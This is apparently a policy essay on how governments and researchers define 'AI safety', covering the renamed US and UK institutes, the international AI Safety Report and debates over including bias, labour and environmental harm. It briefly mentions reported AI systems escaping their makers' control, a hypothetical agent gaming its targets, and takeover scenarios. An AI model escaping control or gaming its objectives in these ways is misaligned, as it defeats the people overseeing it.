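Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. CAISI has also been renamed again and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

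By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Loss of control has meanwhile returned to American politics. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

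### Two editions of the international report

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report on advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired throughout. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, but the writers control the content. The report's scope is therefore partial evidence of where experts draw the boundary when ministers don't set it.

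Governments at first drew the boundary widely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) named biased outputs, alongside deepfakes and scams, as harm that general-purpose AI was already causing. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and 95 other experts, 2025), went further and included chapters on the environment, privacy and copyright. The second edition (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) has no chapters on these subjects. The page counts below come from the contents lists of the two full editions.

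| Topic | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Chapter, 9 pages | Chapter, 5 pages |
| Environment | Chapter, 11 pages | No chapter |
| Bias | Chapter, 8 pages | No chapter |
| Privacy | Chapter, 5 pages, and a section on technical protections | No chapter |
| Copyright | Chapter, 5 pages | No chapter |
| Market concentration | Chapter, 5 pages | No chapter |
| Global divide in AI research | Chapter, 4 pages | No chapter |
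| Loss of control | Chapter, 10 pages | Chapter, 8 pages |
| Human autonomy | No chapter | Chapter, 7 pages |

The 2025 edition has slightly more on the environment than on loss of control. The labour chapter was shorter in 2026, but it still made up roughly a tenth of the part on risks, which shrank from about 96 pages to 52. Both labour chapters are about AI's effect on the job market, and neither edition has a chapter on the people who label data or moderate content.

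After "extensive consultation", Bengio and colleagues decided to concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say that some of these risks are already causing documented harm. They think rigorous analysis is most useful for these risks because so much about them is uncertain. They also wanted to complement other assessments, especially that of the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which considers broader concerns such as human rights and fairness.

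This is a sensible way to divide up work, and it does not imply that bias or pollution matters less than was thought a year earlier. But it does not fully explain the choices. If job losses count as a frontier risk because more capable systems can do more work, there is a similar case for counting electricity use, because more capable systems have tended to need more computing. Bengio made that connection in a late note to the 2025 edition about o3, an OpenAI model that did much better on hard tests by using more computing power per question. The note listed energy use among the risks that the results might affect, alongside labour markets and loss of control.

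### Paris and New Delhi

The summits moved in the opposite direction from the institutes, adding social and environmental aims and dropping "safety" from their titles. The summit at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the one in India a year later was the AI Impact Summit.

The Paris declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, included the future of work and making AI environmentally sustainable among its priorities. The environment was now a problem to manage as well as something AI might help with. But the statement presented these as aims for AI in general, with safety as one item among several, so it did not widen the definition of AI safety. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's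 *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Kyle announced the institute's new name the same week.

India's government connected the two subjects more directly. In a foreword to the 2026 international report, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and called fair access to computing power and data essential. This is a wide view of what safety depends on, but it mostly concerns who gets to use and build AI. The foreword does not mention that poorer countries do much of the world's data labelling. The report had also just dropped its chapter on the global divide in AI research, the topic closest to Vaishnaw's concern.

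### Evidence, expertise or politics?

New evidence explains some of what governments added. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) justified the security focus by citing a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also describe more real cyber-attacks by criminals and state-linked groups using AI. This evidence gave governments good reason to spend more on security.

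Evidence explains the removals much less well, since none of these documents contains a finding that bias, privacy harm or environmental damage had diminished or been exaggerated.

The argument from expertise is stronger. An institute that tests models needs people who understand hacking or biology, and in February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) had only about two dozen researchers, too few to inspect data centres or labelling firms as well. The summit's organisers, Kyle and Bengio's team all said that someone else was dealing with the topics they left out. The membership of Bengio's team also suggests that the narrowing was not a takeover by people worried about extinction. Nelson advised on both editions, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had argued against presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk, joined the writers for the narrower one. But leaving topics to other bodies protects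 people only if those bodies exist and have the money and authority to act, which Birtwistle doubted in Britain's case.

Politics is the best explanation for the American change. The scope shifted after a new president took office, and Lutnick justified it by attacking censorship and regulation, and cited no finding about risk. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) similarly describes a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The government did not lack advice, since several experts had described AI to its own advisory committee as a sociotechnical system in March 2024, according to NAIAC's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024).

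Britain is a mixed case. A Conservative government sent the issue of bias to other forums in 2023 and a Labour government removed it from the institute's work in 2025, so party politics can't fully explain the change. Yet the press release announcing the institute's new name also promoted economic growth and announced an agreement with Anthropic, and Kyle told the committee that the change met "public expectations" without citing any survey. The promise to stay away from freedom of speech is odd, because free speech had not been among the institute's testing priorities. It makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship, a suspicion that Lutnick voiced in Washington less than four months later.

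## Why widen the definition?

Since 2023, governments have mostly narrowed what they mean by AI safety, while several researchers have argued for widening it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that constant talk of extinction puts off people who would otherwise support safety work. Four other arguments for widening the definition concern what the field is for. They don't all justify the same definition, and some make a good case for including bias or privacy but give little reason to include effects on data workers and aquifers.

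### What researchers profess and what they do

Many AI safety researchers would probably agree that their field aims to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many of them use a narrower idea when they decide which work counts as AI safety. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which guides their decisions. Both appear in Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which first describes a field that aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss technical work, say they created it mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

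Examples like these show that the narrow usage exists, but not how common it is. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of academic papers suggests that much of the field's work has little to do with extinction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then turn from what the term means to what it would be best for it to mean, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety explains why the field's typical projects belong together.
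2. A good concept also helps to reduce harm from AI, because it influences which research gets money and which experts politicians consult.
3. The wide definition does both of these things better than the narrow definition or the one that treats AI safety as a branch of engineering.
4. Researchers and policymakers should therefore adopt the wide definition and act on it.

The field's unity does need explaining. It includes philosophers who ask whether any intelligent agent would seek power, and programmers who write software to detect unusual inputs. Both aim to prevent harm from AI. Preventing future catastrophes describes the field less well, since most technical researchers experiment on existing models, and their methods work in much the same way whatever the danger. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training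 data. The engineering definition fits these researchers but leaves out the philosophers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject any definition wider than their own. It would bring in work that doesn't aim to prevent harm, such as designing new forms of political representation, and they can't see what would then unite the field.

Defenders of the narrow definition could reply that it can classify research by its aim, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. Studying a model's inner workings would then count as AI safety if the purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, but not if it was to improve a program that scores loan applications. This rule is clear, but it has the odd result that if two teams ran nearly identical experiments, only the team that connected its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, because the researchers who make that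 connection will mostly be those who already accept the narrow definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for unity is also much stronger for some harms than for others. Hate speech and bomb instructions share a cause and remedies, such as filtering the training data, but a data worker's unpaid overtime shares neither a cause nor remedies with a model that evades its operators. Their definition covers harm from the "development" of AI, but their examples of continuity all concern what finished models do.

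### Three imagined communities

To test whether the wide definition would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the AI safety community, each organised around a different definition.

| Definition | Research that gets priority | Experts whom politicians consult |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Whatever is expected to prevent the most harm from AI | People who know how to prevent harm from AI |
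| Narrow | Whatever is expected to prevent the most catastrophic harm from future systems | People who know how to prevent such catastrophes |
| Engineering | Whatever is expected to prevent the most harm using engineering methods | Engineers who know how to prevent harm from AI |

They conclude that the wide community would prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out useful projects and experts in advance. They add that researchers can check their results more easily on systems that already exist, and that people who understand how technology affects society may have ideas that also help against catastrophes. Under the narrow definition, they argue, a company could talk earnestly about future dangers while resisting effective regulation, a tactic known as "safety-washing".

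A wider definition might draw money and attention away from work on catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect, however, that it won't turn out to have more merit than other work. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely could accept their whole argument and still devote almost all resources to preventing it.

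The weak step is in the first row of the table, where Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the wide community funds research according to how much harm it is expected to prevent. This almost guarantees their conclusion, because a community that can choose any project will do at least as well as one with a shorter list, provided that it chooses perfectly. The comparison is fair in that all three communities are equally idealised. But it compares three goals that people might pursue, whereas a definition settles which projects may apply for money and leaves open how anyone should rank them.

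Real grantmakers don't know how much it costs to reduce each risk, least of all the risk of unprecedented catastrophes. If results on the present harms of existing systems are easier to check, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest, a committee that likes solid results will tend to favour that work, even when a more speculative project would do more good. A broadly defined safety community could therefore neglect catastrophic risk without ever deciding that it mattered less.

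Harding and Kirk-Giannini give no evidence about how funders with wide remits behave. The example of Britain in 2023 isn't encouraging, because the government's wide definition of AI safety had little visible effect on the agenda of its own summit.

The three communities also leave out everyone else who works on AI. If AI ethics researchers already study bias, with their own conferences and funders, then bias still gets studied when the AI safety community is narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore need their claim that the two groups would learn from each other to show that the division does harm. They recommend that both kinds of research appear at the same conferences and that AI companies stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This seems sensible where the groups study the same models. Their argument is a good reason to stop rejecting projects just because the harm they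 address is small or already happening, but it doesn't show that the money would then go where it prevents the most harm.

### Safe to use and safe to make

Coldicutt and her co-authors approach the question from the position of an organisation that wants to buy or use AI. The Lloyd's Register Foundation is paying £180,000 for a review of how safety-critical industries could adopt AI, according to its *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI*. Careful Industries, Coldicutt's research studio, is leading the review.

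*Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, the project's midpoint paper, makes the central claim that an organisation can use an AI system safely only if the developer made it safely and its operation stays safe (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026). There is evidence that making general-purpose AI often injures workers and damages the environment. If both are right, organisations aren't adopting such systems safely, however well the systems work for them.

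The evidence comes from the literature review that accompanies the paper. Coldicutt and colleagues analysed 333 sources on critical infrastructure, worker safety and environmental safety. They limited the search to 20 days, mostly in November 2025, and included news reports, newsletters and social media posts as well as academic research. This is a reasonable way to survey a subject that changes weekly. It can establish that a kind of harm occurs, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often. The review has five main findings:

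- **Supply chains are opaque.** Buyers often can't find out where training data came from, who labelled it or what the system cost the environment, so they can't properly assess the risks.
- **Assurance is too technical.** Existing checks miss many social, environmental and labour effects.
- **Regulation is fragmented.** The European Union, the United States and China take different approaches, and none of them fully deals with supply-chain transparency, worker protection or environmental justice.
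- **Costs and benefits fall on different people.** Those with the least power over AI's development suffer most of the harm.
- **Speed displaces care.** Pressure to release new systems pushes governance and testing aside.

Coldicutt and colleagues use a diagram to show what they want buyers to consider. Its technical stages are hardware, computing infrastructure, data, models, and outputs and deployments. It also includes natural resources, labour, finance and investment, and "social license", meaning the public's willingness to accept the technology. A typical safety test covers the last two technical stages.

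The literature review sets out to examine safety in three areas "rather than redefining the field". Two months later, Coldicutt went further in *"I've got an idea!" On pluralism and resisting deskilling* (2026), a newsletter written after a project workshop in Nairobi. Coldicutt says that for the team "AI safety" means technology that people make, deploy, use and maintain safely, and calls this a high bar that applies "way before" existential risk becomes a concern. Coldicutt sees a strong argument that a technology is unsafe if its makers exploit workers and disregard the planet's limits, and that someone should have to mitigate the harm.

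The foundation expected to launch the full review in June 2026. That May, the workshop's co-host said in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Darling, I don’t have a dream job. I don’t dream of labour* that the project's report on data workers was still forthcoming. In October, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the British Parliament, referred readers to the February paper for the disagreements about AI's risks.

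### Does unsafe creation make a product less safe?

"Safe use needs safe creation" can be a causal claim, that harm during a system's creation makes the finished system more dangerous. It can also be a moral claim, that the harm is wrong in itself and an organisation that buys the system shares responsibility for it. Coldicutt and colleagues make both claims. They write that upstream processes shape the safety, reliability and fairness of the resulting systems, and that exploited workers subsidise the safety of users.

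The causal claim is plausible for data. Someone who has been outlining pedestrians in street scenes for eleven hours may well miss a few, and a self-driving car that learns from those images could miss them too. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* states that the conditions under which people produce data affect the quality, safety and reliability of the AI built on it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of workers the same images but different hours and pay, training a model on each set of labels and comparing the models' mistakes. Coldicutt and colleagues report no such experiment. Their evidence on faulty data mainly concerns text that developers copied from the internet without checking it. Such text is a real danger to users, but it is little evidence of how working conditions affect safety.

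Even if the experiment found a large effect, it would be a weak basis for protecting workers. A company could have five exhausted people label each image and use the majority's answer. The car might then be safe, and the causal claim would give no reason to shorten the workers' hours.

The work that injures content moderators can make the product safer, since it helps to build the product's filters. A data centre that drains an aquifer doesn't cause its chatbot to give worse medical advice, so the causal claim offers almost no support for including environmental damage.

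The case for including most upstream harm in the definition therefore has to be a moral one. Coldicutt and colleagues give the example of cameras that use AI to protect people in a hazardous workplace. The system may be possible only because exploited workers elsewhere labelled its images. A safety assessment that covers only the workplace would count the protection but miss the harm to the labellers. Including that harm requires evidence of their injuries and a reason to hold the buyer or the developer partly responsible, but not evidence that the cameras work badly.

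Calling the problem AI safety also requires a reason, and the comparison with construction doesn't easily provide one. A bridge can be safe to cross even if people died building it. Engineers take the safety of both structures and building sites seriously, but they have separate rules for each and don't call a bridge unsafe because its building site was. Similarly, injuries to data workers could be a serious matter of occupational safety without being a defect of the AI system.

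Coldicutt and colleagues can answer that they are judging a decision to adopt AI, and that this decision may be unsafe even if the product is safe. A public authority that commissions a bridge has to think about the people who will build it. This answer works for "safe adoption", the review's stated subject, but less well when Coldicutt later applies the same test to "AI safety" as a whole.

A lack of transparency is a more practical reason to treat the two problems together. A hospital that can't find out who labelled a system's data can't check the quality of the labels or the treatment of the people who made them. The same records would help with both, so a buyer who asks about one can ask about the other with little extra effort, though this doesn't prove that both harms belong under the word "safety".

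### Small harms and catastrophes

Another reason to widen the definition is that small harms and catastrophes are often connected. They may have the same cause, as hate speech and bomb instructions do. A catastrophe may also be a larger version of a familiar harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that if AI permanently deprived people of political power by undermining democracy, this would be a large-scale version of something that researchers who study AI's social harms have already examined. Finally, many small harms may together cause a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone.

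Common causes have become easier to find now that companies use AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Coldicutt and colleagues note that "loss of control" used to refer to the distant danger of superhuman AI, but agents now make smaller, local losses of control a pressing problem. An agent that manages pumps for a water company might score well on its targets in a way nobody intended. The engineers who correct it will learn something about controlling more capable systems, although their method may fail on a system that can anticipate it.

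In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which harms add up. In an accumulative disaster, AI worsens manipulation, surveillance, cyber-attacks and economic disruption over many years. Each problem weakens the institutions needed to deal with the others. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes permanent collapse. Scholars of global risk use a related term, "polycrisis", for interacting crises in several systems that do more damage together than they would separately.

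Whether damage accumulates depends on how well a society repairs it. To take invented numbers, suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a country's institutions every year, and courts, journalists and voters together repair a fifth of the existing damage each year. The total will climb towards 50 units and level off, because a fifth of 50 is 10. If the damage also weakens the courts and the press, so that only a twentieth is repaired each year, the total will climb towards 200. The theory therefore depends on AI doing harm faster than people can repair it, not just on its doing harm year after year. The most worrying case is one in which AI damages the means of repair.

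Some evidence supports the connections that the theory requires. Coldicutt and colleagues describe energy, water, transport and finance as closely linked systems in which one failure can set off others. They also cite a Bank of England warning that financial firms may come to depend on a small number of AI providers. If many banks rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. An ordinary fault could then cause a financial crisis, though that is still far from the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

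Many social harms will never escalate. A bank's software may wrongly refuse someone a mortgage, or a content moderator may suffer from nightmares for years, without making civilisation any more fragile. Coal smoke killed people in industrial cities for generations, and their governments survived. Treating every injury as a first step towards collapse would exaggerate the danger and overlook the fact that the moderator's suffering matters whether or not it leads to anything else.

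Kasirzadeh's accumulative theory brings more topics under the narrow definition without changing it. If mass surveillance could contribute to an irreversible collapse, then people who care only about existential risk already have a reason to study it. Critch reasoned this way in giving research on fairness and accountability high scores for preventing extinction. The theory could help the two research communities cooperate. But it gives no reason to study harms that stay small. To include those, advocates of the wide definition need the simpler claim that people should prevent harm even when it won't contribute to a catastrophe.

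The theory does, however, weaken the common argument that the definition should stay narrow because everyday harms distract from catastrophe. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which of those harms will combine to cause one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would add that if misinformation researchers must first prove that misinformation could lead to disaster, the people who already believe in such routes to disaster will decide whose work counts as AI safety.

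### Whose safety, and who decides?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because someone has to decide which risks and harms matter and whose values a system should follow. In their view, no single group of experts should make those decisions, and certainly not technologists alone.

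Safety engineers accept that the people exposed to a risk should help to judge whether it is acceptable, as Habli argued. Lazar and Nelson in effect apply the same principle to the choice of which risks the field should study. If the people who will bear a harm should help to decide how much of it is tolerable, it would be strange to exclude them from deciding what counts as harm.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, countries outside the network of state safety institutes can't shape the agenda and miss the chance to test foreign systems, which may be safe where they were first deployed and unsafe elsewhere. Safety proposals may assume working courts, reliable electricity, a data protection authority with real powers and a press strong enough to expose failures. Suppose a welfare office uses software that wrongly rejects one claim in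 a hundred. Most of the people wrongly rejected may get their money late if they can appeal to a tribunal, but without one their families are left with nothing. A laboratory test of the software would miss this difference because it would give the same result in both countries.

In a discussion of global AI safety that Brookings (2025) transcribed, a speaker describing the experience of Indigenous peoples put the question more angrily, asking, "Safety for whom? Safety from what?" The speaker said others treat Indigenous people as a source to extract from rather than as colleagues, and contrasted warnings about "tomorrow's artificial gods" with "today's artificial costs". Coldicutt reports that Elizabeth Wamicha of the Kenyan company Qhala said at the Nairobi workshop that the real power lies further up the supply chain than data or computing, with whoever decides what to make and deploy.

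All this is a good argument for changing who takes part, but it doesn't follow that the definition should be wide. People in Nairobi would also die in an engineered pandemic, and a fair assembly of citizens from every continent might decide that AI safety should concentrate on preventing one. A wide definition wouldn't guarantee anyone a say either. The British government's 2023 definition included harm to individuals and societies everywhere, but officials in London still chose the summit's topics. Lazar and Nelson's question is a reason not to settle on the narrow definition before most of the affected people have had a chance to object, but it is a weaker reason to choose any particular definition.

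The question is also hard to fit into the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer. They say questions about power and legitimacy, which they associate with Lazar's work, aren't naturally about reducing harm, and they leave such research outside AI safety.

Some critics think those questions should stay outside the definition. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes a discussion in which one speaker's broad account of safety included justice, labour exploitation, human rights and environmental harm. Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the university, asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when it becomes part of safety. People might treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. For example, a company could give its content moderators shorter shifts and good counselling, record a fall in trauma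 and report that its AI had become safer to make. The moderators might still have no union, no say in what they must view and no share of the system's earnings.

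## Where should a wide definition stop?

A wide definition of AI safety has to leave something out, or "safe" will just mean "good". Critics have made this complaint since the first AI safety summit, though they disagree about what to leave out.

### If everything is a safety matter

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, commented on the Bletchley Declaration in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). He said it stretched "safety" from avoiding catastrophe and threats to life and limb to securing human rights and the United Nations' development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Two studies from the University of York quote this as a warning against overloading safety engineering. Neither quotes his next remark, in which he hoped that governments had recognised that the existential risk framing was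 "unduly restrictive".

The declaration is a weak example of a stretched definition. Its list of values, which Tasioulas and two colleagues quote in The Conversation, includes safety alongside human rights, fairness and privacy, so it doesn't treat fairness as a kind of safety. The event's title stretched the definition by putting all these subjects under the heading of an AI Safety Summit.

Albergotti made a more practical objection in 2024, using the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects people from injury at work. If OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs, check that every product was safe and cut workplaces' carbon emissions, the job would be too big for any single agency or profession. Albergotti therefore thinks nobody should put all of AI's effects under one term.

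But a field can cover much more than any one agency does. The United States has separate agencies for workplace, aircraft and consumer product safety, and all of them call their work "safety". The comparison with OSHA also supports including data workers, as a wide definition would. OSHA exists to protect workers, so if it is the model for AI safety, injuries to data workers fit the term better than the threat of a rogue superintelligence does.

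Fearnley and Habli describe the expansion of "safety" without judging whether it is progress. They use the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to expand in two directions. In the 1970s "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word has since expanded vertically, to milder cases such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of case such as bullying among adults at work, shunning and online abuse.

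Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of AI safety has expanded from engineers' traditional concern with health, property and the environment. It has expanded vertically from trauma to anxiety and diminished wellbeing, and horizontally to biased algorithms, damage to democracy and existential risk. Defenders of the narrow definition therefore can't claim it is the original meaning, because a takeover by superintelligent machines is as new to safety engineering as an unfair loan decision. Fearnley and Habli compare definitions and give examples but don't count how often people use each one, so their study doesn't show how widely the broader meanings have been adopted.

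*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) would widen the definition further. It proposes a class of safety concerns about people's emotional lives, including alienation from their own feelings and damage to relationships.

Fearnley and Habli think safety cases benefit when "safety" could mean many things, because a company then has to specify which harms it has considered, why they matter and for whom it has reduced the risk. They also see drawbacks, such as disputes between researchers over what belongs in the field. In their view, treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless", while an overly narrow definition could miss real and pressing harms.

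Widening a definition isn't necessarily a mistake. Habli and McDermid (2024) recount in *Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms* that environmental damage became one of safety engineering's main concerns only in recent years, largely because of the climate crisis. A broad definition also still allows people to set priorities. Medicine includes both head colds and heart transplants, and hospitals decide whom to treat first.

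Engineers select in a similar way when they ask whether a risk is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues count even temporary frustration or sadness as psychological harm, but a chatbot that sometimes frustrates people can still be safe if that risk is acceptable. This is a good answer to the objection that a wide definition excludes nothing, provided someone can estimate the risk.

### What existing methods can assess

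Fearnley and colleagues, ten researchers at York who include engineers and philosophers, limit AI safety to harms that safety methods can handle. They include psychological harm because psychologists have tools for measuring it and governments already regulate it on social media. Australia, for example, passed a law in 2024 banning children under 16 from social media. The researchers exclude systemic harm, in which they include widespread damage to ecosystems.

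Fearnley and colleagues argue that all three parts of a risk assessment (identifying, analysing and evaluating the risk) fail for systemic harm. Such harm develops slowly and indirectly, and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on software, so testing a model's outputs won't reveal it.

To show that psychological harm is more manageable, they draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard engineering tool named after its shape. Theirs concerns toxic output from a chatbot, as when Google's Gemini told someone who had asked a factual question to "please die". An analyst builds the diagram in this order:

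1. Put the unwanted event, toxic output, in the centre, where the knot of the bow tie would be.
2. List its causes on the left. One is that the developer doesn't monitor the system well enough.
3. Between the causes and the knot, add preventive controls, such as more adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the chatbot misbehave.
4. List the consequences on the right, which here are minor and major psychological harms.
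5. Between the knot and the consequences, add reactive controls, which limit the damage once the event has happened. A cap on how much someone can use the chatbot is one example, and could be stricter for children.
6. In a more detailed version, add whatever could make a control fail, and a further control against that. If testers only write in English, for instance, they may miss abuse in other languages, so the developer could hire testers who speak them.

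The diagram makes it easy to spot a cause that no control addresses. But it has no numbers, so it can't show how likely toxic output is or how many people it would hurt. Fearnley and colleagues present it only as an illustration. It shows that psychological harm fits the format, but not that a safety team could reliably estimate the risk.

Some systemic harm fits the format too. Suppose the event in the centre is a chatbot giving voters the wrong election date. Out-of-date training data could cause it, a check against official sources could prevent it, and a quick correction could limit the number of people who miss the vote. The analysis becomes difficult only when someone asks how many such errors would damage trust in elections. The method works less well for more remote consequences, but that is no reason to exclude all systemic harm.

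Fearnley and colleagues also classify as systemic some harms that researchers have already measured, such as racial bias in access to healthcare. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes an American program that used patients' healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were and identify who needed extra care. Black patients spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The bias reflects a wider social injustice, but it can also leave a sick person without treatment, which is a safety problem in the traditional sense.

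The limits of existing methods also depend on which method an analyst chooses. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats managers and regulators as parts of the system that must prevent accidents. An analyst using STAMP can ask why a regulator never received a warning as well as why a model gave a bad answer. But the paper concedes that few, if any, approaches in computing are known to detect problems that arise between an AI system and its environment. The York researchers are right that this work is immature, but that seems a better reason to develop the methods than to limit the definition to what they can already handle.

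Their test doesn't favour the narrow definition either, because the risk of a takeover by superintelligent AI is at least as hard to evaluate as the risk of systemic harm.

Roytburg and Miller report a related objection from engineers, who find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" hard to turn into changes to a model. This is often true, but a remedy doesn't have to change the model. For example, a welfare office can give people the right to appeal its software's decisions.

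### Would the same test exclude workers and the environment?

Fearnley and colleagues mention poor labour practices only in passing, while surveying other people's calls to include systemic harm. But their reasons for excluding systemic harm don't apply to much of what happens to data workers. A content moderator's trauma is psychological harm to an identifiable person, and it fits a bow-tie diagram at least as well as toxic output does. The central event is prolonged exposure to violent material. High daily quotas are a cause, shorter shifts and blurred images are preventive controls, and counselling is a reactive control.

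Limiting safety to a system's users, whom Fearnley and colleagues often name as the people to protect, would conflict with their own example of Dora, the telephone assistant that might burn out clinicians. If harm to people who work alongside an AI system counts, the only remaining difference between clinicians and data workers is that a data worker's injury usually happens before release. Excluding data workers for that reason is a choice about where the system begins, and doesn't depend on whether anyone can measure the injury.

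Habli and McDermid make that choice more openly. They say that a model might be "safe enough" to use even though upstream harm raises serious ethical or legal concerns about its development. This treats safety as a property of the product. The position is consistent, but it needs its own defence, because the limits of risk assessment don't support it.

The test would still exclude some upstream harm. Low pay is unjust but not necessarily an injury, so a safety assessment might include a moderator's nightmares and leave their wages to employment law.

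Environmental harm divides in a similar way. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes AI's direct use of resources from the wider damage that arises as AI becomes part of economies and infrastructure. A meter can record how much water a data centre takes from a river, and hydrologists can study the effect. It is much harder to estimate what will happen to the climate if AI makes oil cheaper to extract. The York researchers' reasons are grounds for excluding the wider damage but not the harm from direct resource use, and they already list environmental damage as a traditional safety concern.

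### Precision and politics

Some critics would rather avoid the general term. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people should be more precise and talk about deepfakes if they are worried about deepfakes. Yudkowsky also wanted different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly.

This is good advice under any definition, including the narrow one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines how developers could make safety cases for advanced AI, and notes that one definition of catastrophe requires "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without coming near that threshold. An analyst who looks only for catastrophes might ignore a fault that is already hurting people.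 Naming the fault is more useful than arguing about which category it belongs to, although laws and research programmes still need categories.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake". It therefore disputes a possible defence of the narrow definition, which is that the definition concentrates on the most severe harms. None of the 2,182 AI safety papers the study examined names Black communities, and only about 11% mention harm to people. These figures don't fully support the argument, because safety researchers mostly describe what models do, and the study found little about catastrophic harm either. A paper on how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards may mention no group at all, so readers can't tell from it whose suffering the researchers think matters.

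Politics is a more serious worry. In March 2024 a committee that advised the White House on AI discussed what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti that a wide definition would combine political subjects, such as content moderation, with uncontroversial ones, such as preventing biological weapons. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Weeks earlier, Google's Gemini had caused an outcry by depicting America's founders as Black.

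Alondra Nelson replied that several items on the longer list, including young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, had some support from both parties. Her reply is persuasive for those subjects, but it leaves out racial bias, the subject that most worried the critics.

Later events partly confirmed the fear. When the American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, both moved away from contested social issues but kept their work on biological, chemical and cyber threats. The American institute's new task list left out loss of control, so the politics hurt some work on extreme risks, though not the weapons research people had worried about. A narrower name might not have protected the work on loss of control, because the new administration also opposed regulation in general.

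### Safety-washing

"Safety-washing" has two meanings, and each supports a different side of the argument. Fearnley and Habli use it to mean presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. For example, a company would want its chatbot to make fewer factual errors anyway, because accurate products sell, but it can also advertise the improvement as a safety achievement. A wide definition gives companies more such opportunities. A company that blocks insults can announce an investment in safety while doing nothing about a harder problem, such as the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses.

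Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term for companies that talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules for the present. After the Bletchley summit, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly said that governments shouldn't use frontier AI as "an excuse to avoid regulating" well-established harms.

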